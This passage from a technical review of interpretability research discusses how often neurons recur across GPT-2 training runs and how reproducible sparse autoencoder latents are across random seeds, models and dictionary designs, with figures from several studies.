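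Stolfo and colleagues found that the unembedding in GPT-2 small shrinks about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions almost to nothing. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to those dimensions. They also found such neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. On repeated text, where a model can easily become overconfident, the neurons lowered its confidence.

This is good evidence that the same mechanism develops in different model families. The researchers identified entropy neurons in each model by their weights and effects and didn't correlate activations between models, so the result doesn't show that particular neurons match.

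### Changes during training

Nandan and colleagues tracked the five GPT-2 small runs through training, using 5 million tokens of text. They found that 4.74 percent of neurons passed the 0.5 threshold after 100,000 training steps, 5.56 percent after 200,000 and 5.71 percent after 300,000. Most of the recurrence was therefore present a quarter of the way through training. They examined no earlier checkpoint, so it is unknown when the recurrence first appeared.

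The final figure is not directly comparable with the 4.16 percent that Gurnee and colleagues found, because the two studies used different amounts of text and calculated their percentages differently. Nandan and colleagues compared the reference run with one other run at a time and averaged the resulting percentages, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's excess correlation over four runs before applying the threshold.

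More than 80 percent of the neurons that passed at one checkpoint passed again at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90 percent did. This stability adds little evidence for universality, because if the networks change slowly late in training, both neurons in a matched pair will tend to stay the same.

Nandan and colleagues tested whether recurring neurons matter by setting the neurons' outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. They also report that removing "all non-universal neurons" produced minimal change, and conclude that the recurring neurons are core components of the model's algorithm.

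Taken literally, the result that GPT-2 small predicts almost as well without its non-universal neurons is very hard to believe. About 94 percent of its neurons fell below the threshold for universality, so removing them all would leave roughly 2,100 of 36,864. The layers that contain these neurons hold about two thirds of the model's weights outside its token embeddings, so the result would mean that the model barely needs those layers.

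Elsewhere, the paper calls the comparison group "control (non-universal)" neurons, which suggests a smaller sample. But it doesn't give the group's size or the selection method, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. If they removed equal numbers from both groups, the experiment would show that a recurring neuron matters more than an average one, which is plausible because recurring neurons have large weights. It wouldn't show that the model can do without the other neurons. It also wouldn't separate the effect of recurrence from the effect of large weights, because that would require a control group with weights of similar size.

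### Recurrence in larger models

Recurrence may become rarer as models grow, since a smaller percentage of neurons recur in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues raised this possibility but left the question open. Size cannot explain all of the variation in their results, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small but a percentage close to that of GPT-2 medium.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, examined much larger models, with up to about 30 billion parameters. They compared model families instead of seeds, pairing models of similar size from Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5. These families split text into tokens differently, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text that began and ended at token boundaries in both models. They counted two neurons as a match if each was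 the other's most correlated counterpart, with no minimum correlation.

The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. From the smallest network, with about 40,000 neurons, to the largest, with 2 million, the number of matches rose by a factor of 7 to 15, while the fraction of neurons that matched fell to between 14 and 31 percent of its starting value. When the researchers shuffled one model's inputs, only 20 to 100 matches remained and the trend disappeared. The exponents fell in the same range for most of the vision models they tried, but not for DINOv3, whose training constrains its internal representations in an unusual way.

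To explain the trend, Dravid and colleagues modelled a network as having limited room to give features neurons of their own. It does best to isolate the most important features and leave the others mixed together. Let s be the variance that a neuron's main feature contributes, divided by the variance from everything else. If two networks have neurons with the same main feature and the same s, but unrelated mixtures of everything else, the correlation between the neurons is

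r = s / (1 + s)

If a neuron's main feature accounts for half its variance, then s = 1 and the neuron's correlation with its counterpart is 0.5. If the feature accounts for only a fifth of the variance, the correlation is 0.2. A larger network has clean neurons for more features, but the number of these features grows more slowly than the network.

The model also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as language models get larger while the others don't, and measurements supported this. In one example, the researchers compared a single pair of neurons from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, both of which had appeared to respond to JavaScript. They used each neuron to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in six languages. About 98 percent of what the matched neuron selected was JavaScript, compared with 9 percent for the unmatched one.

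### Different features or the wrong unit

The count may be low because the models learned mostly different features, or because they learned similar features but distributed them differently over their neurons. Gurnee and colleagues favour the second explanation, and call their result further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does.

Most of the evidence fits their view. The neurons that fail to match look like mixtures, and the recurring ones look like detectors for single features. The locations of prediction and suppression neurons are also very similar across the five runs. The equation above shows that the count could be low even if two networks had exactly the same features. It isn't evidence that they do, because Dravid and colleagues assumed a common set of features when they derived it. Excess correlation also misses features that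 two runs represent along different axes, as in the earlier example with axes turned by 45 degrees.

The models could still have learned different features. Networks trained on modular addition learn different frequencies from different seeds, and two language models with different rare features would also have many unmatched neurons. In the deeper layers of the 2015 image classifiers, even weighted sums of one network's neurons did not closely match the neurons of another. The researchers didn't know whether this was because the networks differed or because their method of fitting the sums was inadequate.

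The shared fraction of features could even be below the 1 to 5 percent, because a model in superposition has more features than neurons and several recurring neurons can represent the same feature. To choose between the two explanations, researchers need units that can point in any direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues suggested repeating their experiment with the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, and later work, including a comparison of a transformer with a Mamba model, matched latents rather than relying on neurons alone.

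## Sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same activations

Many researchers have hoped that sparse autoencoders could list every feature in a model. With a complete list, they might be able to check safety properties, such as whether the model will ever lie. Paulo and Belrose point out that this hope assumes that a network has one correct decomposition into features and that an autoencoder can find it.

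In January 2025 they published a direct test, which appeared at ICLR in 2026. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, using the same text in the same order, and changed only the random seed for the starting weights. If there is one correct dictionary and autoencoders find it, both runs should learn the same latents, though in a different order.

The main experiment used the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, which outputs 768 numbers for each token. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents, used the TopK design and trained on 8 billion tokens.

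### Matching two dictionaries

Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is its direction in the dictionary. The two vectors are equal at the start of training but can drift apart, so Paulo and Belrose matched latents on both:

1. They scaled all the vectors to length 1 and computed the cosine between every decoder vector in one dictionary and every decoder vector in the other, about a billion cosines in all.
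2. They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine.
3. They repeated both steps with the encoder vectors.
4. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

The pairing with the highest total cosine doesn't always include the best single pair. Suppose latent A₁ has a cosine of 0.9 with B₁ and 0.8 with B₂, while A₂ has a cosine of 0.8 with B₁ and 0.1 with B₂. Pairing A₁ with B₁ leaves A₂ with B₂, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, for a total of 1.6. The shared fraction hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose ignored such conflicts and let each latent take its nearest counterpart, even if another latent had already taken it.

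### What a cosine of 0.7 means

The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. A cosine of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations above zero. When one direction is compared with 32,768 random ones, the highest cosine is typically about 0.15.

Trained decoder vectors crowd together in some parts of activation space, so they are not random directions. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a null baseline that randomly rotates one whole dictionary, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair of latents reached 0.7.

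Accidental matches are therefore not a concern, but latents with a cosine of 0.7 can still differ substantially. The angle between them is about 46 degrees, so a latent halfway between two perpendicular directions would pass the threshold with both. In the Pythia experiment, however, the matched cosines formed a high group and a low group, so most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly not.

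Similar directions also tend to have similar meanings. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model describe each latent in a sample of matched pairs, then rate the similarity of the two descriptions in each pair from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, compared with 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58, and 1.7 for pairs with the lowest cosines.

### How many latents came back

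Only 42 percent of the latents in the Pythia experiment were shared. For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, 30 percent were shared, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer, for nine in total. On average, about 35 percent of the latents in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42 percent chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, as a later study with 96 seeds confirmed. The proportion found in only one run fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so more runs would probably not find a counterpart for every latent.

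Rarely active latents were the least likely to recur, but many unmatched latents were active more often than latents that all nine runs had found. Song and colleagues found a steadier trend in their Pythia-160M autoencoders, where the average cosine similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent.

The mismatch would matter less if the unmatched latents were just noise. To check, Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each latent from examples of text that activated it. The language model then used the explanation to guess which of 200 new passages activated the latent, half of which did. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the average explanation scored 0.72.

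Latents found in more runs had better scores on average, but many latents found in only one run also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, although the latent's cosine similarity with its assigned partner was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, so it doesn't show how common such latents are. Still, any single run seems to miss some interpretable features that another run would find.

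### Larger dictionaries and more active latents

The shared fraction fell when Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries or let more latents be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was nearly constant across the middle layers of the model and lower in the early layers and the last one.

Lim and colleagues measured how the stability of latents in Pythia-70M autoencoders depends on k, the number of active latents. They trained three autoencoders at each value of k, with 8,192 latents each, and called a latent stable if it had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with some latent in both of the other runs. After 1 billion tokens, 64 percent of latents were stable at k = 64, 56 percent at k = 128, and 3.4 percent at k = 256. Part of the drop came from dead latents, which never activate and made up 69 percent of the dictionary at k = 256. But only about 16 percent of the latents that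 did activate were stable.

A larger dictionary may match less well because it offers more ways to divide up the same information. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small. They asked whether any of the dictionaries could be canonical, meaning unique, complete, and made of units that don't split into smaller ones.

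To test for completeness, they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. A latent's cosine similarity to its closest match in the smaller dictionary predicted the result fairly well, with a dividing line at about 0.7. By that standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary had no close counterpart in the 768-latent dictionary, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was therefore missing features, and had not just merged them into broader ones.

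Latents in larger dictionaries were often combinations of simpler directions. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder vectors of one dictionary to see whether a few such directions could rebuild each vector. The second autoencoder split a latent for Albert Einstein into directions including science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E. It used an average of four directions per latent and explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder vectors.

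The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents uses two of them to describe a blue square, but a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. Since there are far more combinations of concepts than latents, two large dictionaries could easily learn different combinations. This is a plausible reason for the lower overlap, but none of these studies tested it directly.

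Spare latents can also reduce the overlap between two dictionaries when both contain all the true features. Song and colleagues showed this by training autoencoders with 160 latents on artificial data made from 80 known features. The average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.95, but the average between two dictionaries was only 0.77, because the runs used their spare latents differently. When the autoencoders had only 80 latents for 800 features, both averages were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60. Two dictionaries can therefore differ because they have too many latents or too few.

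### Earlier reports of over 90 percent

These low figures surprised researchers partly because earlier work had found much more agreement. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94 percent of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) also found that standard autoencoders on GPT-2 small learned similar features from different seeds.

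Paulo and Belrose suggest that the results differ because the earlier dictionaries were smaller and used the standard ReLU design, where the newer ones used TopK. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Braun and colleagues' dictionary was not much smaller than the 32,768-latent dictionaries for Pythia. It had 46,080 latents, about 26,000 of which were active at least once in a sample of 500,000 tokens. The matching rule may also contribute, because Leask and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, and requiring the encoder vectors to match as well can only lower the number of matches.

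The activation function seems to matter. When Paulo and Belrose trained several designs on GPT-2, ReLU autoencoders overlapped more across seeds than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. They attribute seed dependence in general to the training objective, which has many local optima, so different starting weights lead to different solutions. TopK may make this worse because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the input can replace one of the top k latents with another.

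But Song and colleagues found the opposite order. They tuned each design to maximize the average decoder cosine similarity after Hungarian matching. On Pythia-160M, TopK scored 0.82 and standard ReLU scored 0.47. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the scores were 0.79 and 0.57. The best scores came from dictionaries of 16,384 latents with k = 20 for Pythia, and 65,536 latents with k = 80 for Gemma.

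A score of 0.82 is the average cosine across pairs, not the share of latents that match. It could come from a dictionary in which half the pairs are identical and the rest have cosines of 0.64, or from one in which every pair has a cosine of 0.82. The average also includes latents that are almost never active, and Song and colleagues say that a large number of these lowered the ReLU score on Pythia. The conflict between the two papers is therefore smaller than it appears from their headline numbers, but it's still unclear from them which design is more stable.

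### Changing the amount of data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied how much data an autoencoder needs before its latents stop changing much. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives the percentage of latents shared with the reference for three models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token.

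| Model | Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

The autoencoders reconstructed activations well long before their latents stabilized. One way to test reconstruction is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's output and measure how much of its ability to predict text the model keeps. In the BatchTopK runs on Gemma, the model kept about 98 percent with an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens, compared with 99 percent for the reference. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a reproducible set of features.

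These figures depend heavily on the threshold. In the 5-million-token BatchTopK run on Gemma, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on the same partner for 67 percent of latents, but only 2.2 percent also had both cosines above 0.7. The threshold can also change which design looks more stable. For Qwen3-8B at 50 million tokens, ReLU led by 30 percent to 18 at a threshold of 0.7, but BatchTopK led by 73 to 62 at 0.3. Leask and colleagues had also found that no single cutoff suits every model. In two Gemma dictionaries, latents were largely redundant at cosines above 0.4.

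The experiment has two weaknesses as a measure of reproducibility. Ghosh and colleagues state that they used the same number of training steps for every budget, but also that they used each selected activation only once. Both can't be true if the batch size was fixed, so the runs with less data may have had fewer steps. The autoencoders may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs the paper describes, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the seeds were different.

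Dictionaries would be easier to match if they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind, that every autoencoder in it had started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains why another group succeeded in matching latents between neighbouring layers.

### Crowded latents recur more often

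Training several autoencoders to find out which latents are stable takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run, using six statistics for each latent, including how often and how strongly it activates. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, their term for the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

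They measured accuracy as the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. At k = 64, crowding alone scored 0.816, activation frequency alone 0.610, and all six statistics together 0.869. They left out latents that matched in only one of the other two runs, which probably made prediction easier.

A predictor fitted to Pythia-70M scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, almost as high as the 0.852 for one fitted to Pythia-160M's own latents. On GPT-2 small, with the statistics rescaled to suit that model, it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for one fitted to GPT-2 small's own latents.

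Latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because every run would have to find a direction that stood alone, while a crowded region would leave more freedom. They suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts for which every run learns many latents, while isolated latents may result by chance from the starting weights.

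The median correlation between a stable latent's activations and those of its match was 0.90, while for the next-best candidate it was at most 0.03. This is evidence that stable latents match their true counterparts, rather than passing 0.7 with a neighbour because a crowded region offers many directions to match. It is also evidence against the idea that different runs reproduce only a common subspace, at least for the stable latents. The researchers didn't test whether matched latents also have the same effect on the model's output.

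Lim and colleagues also warn that every run saw the text in the same order, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiment. This probably makes dictionaries easier to match, so the shared fraction might be lower if the order changed as well.

### A useful decomposition or the true one

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete or universal list of the features a model uses. They see feature discovery as a search for useful categories, which researchers can then divide into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues take a similar view of dictionary size and advise researchers to choose whatever size suits the task.

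Song and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. They want researchers to report consistency between runs as a standard measure of quality, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If latents change with every run, researchers have to interpret them again each time, and others can't reproduce findings about particular latents. Song and colleagues also argue that stability makes even a merely useful decomposition more valuable.

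They support their optimism with a theorem. Suppose that every input is an exact sum of at most k dictionary vectors, and that different sums never give the same result. Then, with suitable data, the dictionary is unique except for the order and scale of its vectors. But the theorem guarantees this for a set of inputs whose size is

k · C(n, k)²

where n is the number of latents and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For the Pythia dictionary with n = 16,384 and k = 20, this comes to roughly 10¹³³ inputs, while the autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens. Far less data may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Real autoencoders also leave some reconstruction error, which the theorem doesn't allow.

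Consistency between runs doesn't show that the latents correspond to anything the model uses, since two autoencoders with the same seed and data can produce identical dictionaries either way. A method that was perfectly consistent at each dictionary size could also give different latents in a dictionary of 16,000 than in one of 65,000. Disagreement between runs is similarly limited as evidence against a single correct list of features, because dictionaries with spare latents failed to match even on Song and colleagues' artificial data, which had a correct list by construction.

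Each of these experiments compares autoencoders trained on the same model, so none measures universality between models. The 42 percent figure is not an estimate of how many features two Pythia models would share, or a strict upper limit on that number. But if 58 percent of latents go unmatched even within one model, finding the same percentage between two different models is no evidence that their features differ. A fair comparison would train at least two autoencoders with different seeds on each model and check whether latents match less often between models than within one.

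## Ninety-six autoencoders on one GPT-2 layer

Comparing two autoencoders shows whether a latent recurred once, but not how likely it is to recur. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations to estimate that probability for each latent. They wanted to know which latents recur and what the others represent.

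The activations came from the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Each model was a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active on each token. All of them trained on the same 1 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

### Reappearance probability

Gerasimov and colleagues chose one run as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95 dictionaries. Their estimate of the reappearance probability of latent i is

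p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a latent at a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to latent i) / 95

They called a latent stable if p̂ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, a stable latent reappears in at least 91 runs and an unstable one in at most 4. Their matching rule let several latents share a counterpart, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same matches.

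The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. About 52 percent of latents were stable and 10 percent were unstable, so latents differ greatly in reproducibility, which is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's nine runs. The remaining 38 percent fell between the cut-offs and, judging from the overall average, reappeared in roughly 60 percent of runs. A second table gives 45 percent stable and 8 percent unstable for the same layer and dictionary size, so these fractions are uncertain by several percentage points.

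The average of 0.75 is also the expected fraction of features shared by any two of these runs. It is much higher than the 30 and 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose reported, partly because they required the encoder vectors to match as well. They also used different models and larger dictionaries.

Stability varied by layer and model. In GPT-2, the unstable fraction fell from 22 percent in layer 4 to 3 percent in layer 10. In Gemma-2 2B, it fell from 4 percent in layer 7 to less than 1 percent in layer 18. Pythia-160M was less regular, with an unstable fraction in layer 7 of 6 percent for 16,384 latents and 47 percent for 65,536.

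### Stability and reconstruction

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several types of autoencoder on the GPT-2 layer. The table shows those with about 60 active latents per token. The ReLU type uses the standard L1 penalty on total activity. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and switches the latent off when its activation is below that threshold. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

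| Type | Active latents | Explained variance (%) | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6 | 71.6 | 2.8 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.3 | 9.7 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |

This supports Paulo and Belrose, who found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones, over Song and colleagues, who found the reverse. But the ReLU autoencoder leaves about one and a half times as much variance unexplained as the TopK one. Autoencoders that reconstruct equally well can still differ in stability. A TopK autoencoder with 80 active latents and a JumpReLU one with 93 both explained 90.2 percent of the variance, but 11.8 percent of the TopK latents were unstable, compared with 3.8 percent of the JumpReLU latents.

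Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training data for the TopK design from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With more data, the unstable fraction fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent, while the stable fraction kept rising slowly.

### Removing stable and unstable latents

Counting latents gives each one the same weight, whether or not the reconstruction depends on it. To measure importance, Gerasimov and colleagues set the activations of randomly chosen latents to zero. They recorded how much the explained variance fell, then fed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 to see how much worse the model predicted the next token.

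For every stable latent they removed in one condition, they removed four unstable ones in the other, because unstable latents are less active. On average, each unstable latent was active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for each stable one. At four to one, the removed unstable latents therefore accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations as the removed stable ones. Even so, removing them barely changed the explained variance and only modestly worsened prediction, whereas removing the stable latents did much more damage.

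Weighted by the same frequencies, and with 64 of 16,384 latents active on each token, stable latents account for very roughly 59 percent of all activations and unstable ones for 4.5 percent. The unstable share of activations is about half the unstable share of latents, and the masking results suggest that unstable latents carry an even smaller share of the useful signal.

The experiment averaged its results over ordinary text, so it gave little weight to features that are rare but matter a great deal when they occur. It also compared only the two extremes, so it provides little evidence about the 38 percent of latents in between.

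### Word fragments and phrases

Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each latent and test the description, much as Paulo and Belrose had done. Among the descriptions that worked reasonably well, "substring" appeared in 39 percent of those for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4 percent of those for unstable latents and 32 percent of those for stable ones.

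Typical unstable latents responded to words that start with "Tro", words that end in "-el", or surnames that start with "Hart". Typical stable ones responded to the phrase "no longer", to reflexive pronouns, or to words about peace and calm. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 could tell descriptions of the two kinds apart with 88 percent accuracy.

Many latents that respond to word fragments are stable, however. About 740 stable latents had "substring" in their descriptions, compared with about 400 unstable ones, because stable latents are much more numerous overall.

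### A shared region with different axes

When a latent from one run does not reappear in another, the other run may not have captured the information at all, or it may have divided the same information along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the information is often divided differently, based on three pieces of evidence from the decoder vectors.

They first calculated effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions a set of vectors fills, with weakly used dimensions counting for less. In samples of equal size, the unstable latents filled about 65 percent of the layer's 768 dimensions and the stable ones about 81 percent. Next, they fitted a subspace to one run's unstable latents. It captured another run's unstable latents almost as well as a subspace fitted directly to those latents. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to identify one run's unstable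 latents from their decoder vectors, and it worked nearly as well on the other runs.

The unstable latents therefore occupy much the same region in every run, though each run divides it differently. The region is low-dimensional only by comparison, with about 500 dimensions, or 65 percent of 768.

To check that a shared region could cause this kind of instability, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrestricted directions, while the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly, and the latents for them reappeared in nearly every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25 percent of the time.

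A plane causes trouble because different combinations of features can add up to the same point. Suppose that three features lie in the plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Then the first plus the third equals the second:

(1, 0) + (−1/2, √3/2) = (1/2, √3/2)

Such a data point could contain the second feature alone or the other two together, and no autoencoder can distinguish these cases. This ambiguity violates the main condition of Song and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, that different sums never give the same result. The 80 unrestricted features satisfy that condition because any 32 of them are linearly independent, which means two different sums of eight can't be equal.

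Differences in how runs place latents within the plane probably don't fully explain a reappearance rate as low as 25 percent. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so about three quarters of the latents would match even if two runs each placed just three evenly spaced latents in the plane. The learned latents therefore probably also point partly out of the plane, in directions that differ between runs.

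Gerasimov and colleagues later recovered some of the 20 features. They took data points with one active unstable latent, subtracted what the stable latents had reconstructed, and clustered the remainders. This worked only because they knew how many features to look for.

The synthetic model shows that a shared low-dimensional region is enough to make latents unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. The account also doesn't extend to stable latents. Lim and colleagues found that the activations of stable latents track those of their matches, most closely in crowded regions.

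### Concepts that form curves

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests why many directions might share a few dimensions. Some concepts, such as temperature, vary continuously, and models tend to represent them along a curve or curved surface. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a loop. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from Wednesday's position to Thursday's, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the loop.

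An autoencoder can describe a curve only with straight directions, using either a few latents that span the flat subspace containing the curve or many latents that each cover one stretch of the curve. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that, in a toy experiment on points around a circle, autoencoders can slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active less often. Nothing determines where one latent's stretch ends and the next begins, so two runs can divide the same circle at different points.

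Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama and found a mixture of the two strategies. The autoencoders used many more latents for each curve than its dimensions required, and the latents overlapped. On the curve for years, some latents followed the last digit, activating every ten years, while others followed the decade.

They conclude that different seeds may produce different but equally valid decompositions. This is their interpretation of earlier results on instability, which they did not test by measuring across seeds. If it is right, we should compare whole curves between runs, and counting matched latents understates how much the runs share. But it's unclear how much of the instability in GPT-2 this explains, because the unstable latents there mostly respond to word fragments rather than to dates or colours.

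### A GPT-2 with random weights

Latents might also recur because of the text or the architecture, regardless of what the model has learned. To rule this out, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable fraction fell sharply, and most latents were unstable across a wide range of cosine thresholds. The high stability in the trained model therefore depends on its training.

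Latents from the random model could still get descriptions that scored well, so the descriptions did not reveal this problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had already found this in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version of the test, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They then trained autoencoders on the activations and had a language model describe 100 latents from each. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially with the larger models. Scores fell to near chance in a control that fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

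A likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which token it received, and a latent that responds to one token is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety. They recommend random networks as a routine baseline.

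The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a practical filter for latents. This filter would remove most of the latents from a random network, but it would also remove unstable latents that carry real information in a shared region.

### Making dictionaries more stable

To reduce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors from several autoencoders, dropped near duplicates, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. They built a new autoencoder from these vectors and tuned it briefly on about 2 million tokens. It had fewer unstable latents than an ordinary autoencoder and explained almost as much variance. Descriptions of its latents were slightly more accurate, but it did slightly worse on two tests of how well latents isolate particular concepts.

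Pooling requires training several autoencoders instead of one. It improves stability partly because the researchers selected latents that had recurred. Tuning made some of these latents less stable again, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. The researchers' finding of no trade-off applies only to pooled dictionaries, and doesn't show that a single training run could do as well. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a simpler method, which averages the reconstructions of autoencoders trained from different starting weights. This method keeps every run's latents, so the combined dictionary grows with each run.

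A second approach restricts where the decoder vectors can point. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each vector to be a weighted average of real data points, or close to one. On DINOv2, a vision model, the average cosine between matched latents from different seeds was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK, and both designs explained about 89 percent of the variance. However, the vectors within each dictionary also became more alike. Their stable rank, another measure of how many dimensions they fill, was 6, compared with 142 for TopK. Vectors that point in similar directions have higher cosines even when they don't correspond, so the gain may be partly an artefact. Gerasimov and colleagues also could not get competitive reconstruction with the method on text.

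Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, put the latents in a fixed order by training the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on to each reconstruct the input. On artificial data, the average cosine between learned and true features rose from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma-2 2B, with 4,096 latents, only the first thousand or so were more stable than in Matryoshka autoencoders, a related design that orders latents only in groups. Average stability was lower, and reconstruction was slightly worse.

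The most recent method, from *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), replaces the encoder with a search for the best sparse combination for each input. An ordinary encoder estimates all the activations in one step. In tests on two vision and two language models, the average cosine between matched latents was 0.84, compared with about 0.71 for six existing designs, though the best of those was only about 2 percent behind. Training on Pythia-160M took eight to ten times as long as for TopK, and the researchers didn't test models with billions of parameters. On artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more across seeds were also closer to the true features (r = 0.90), which supports Song and colleagues' view that consistency is a useful measure of quality.

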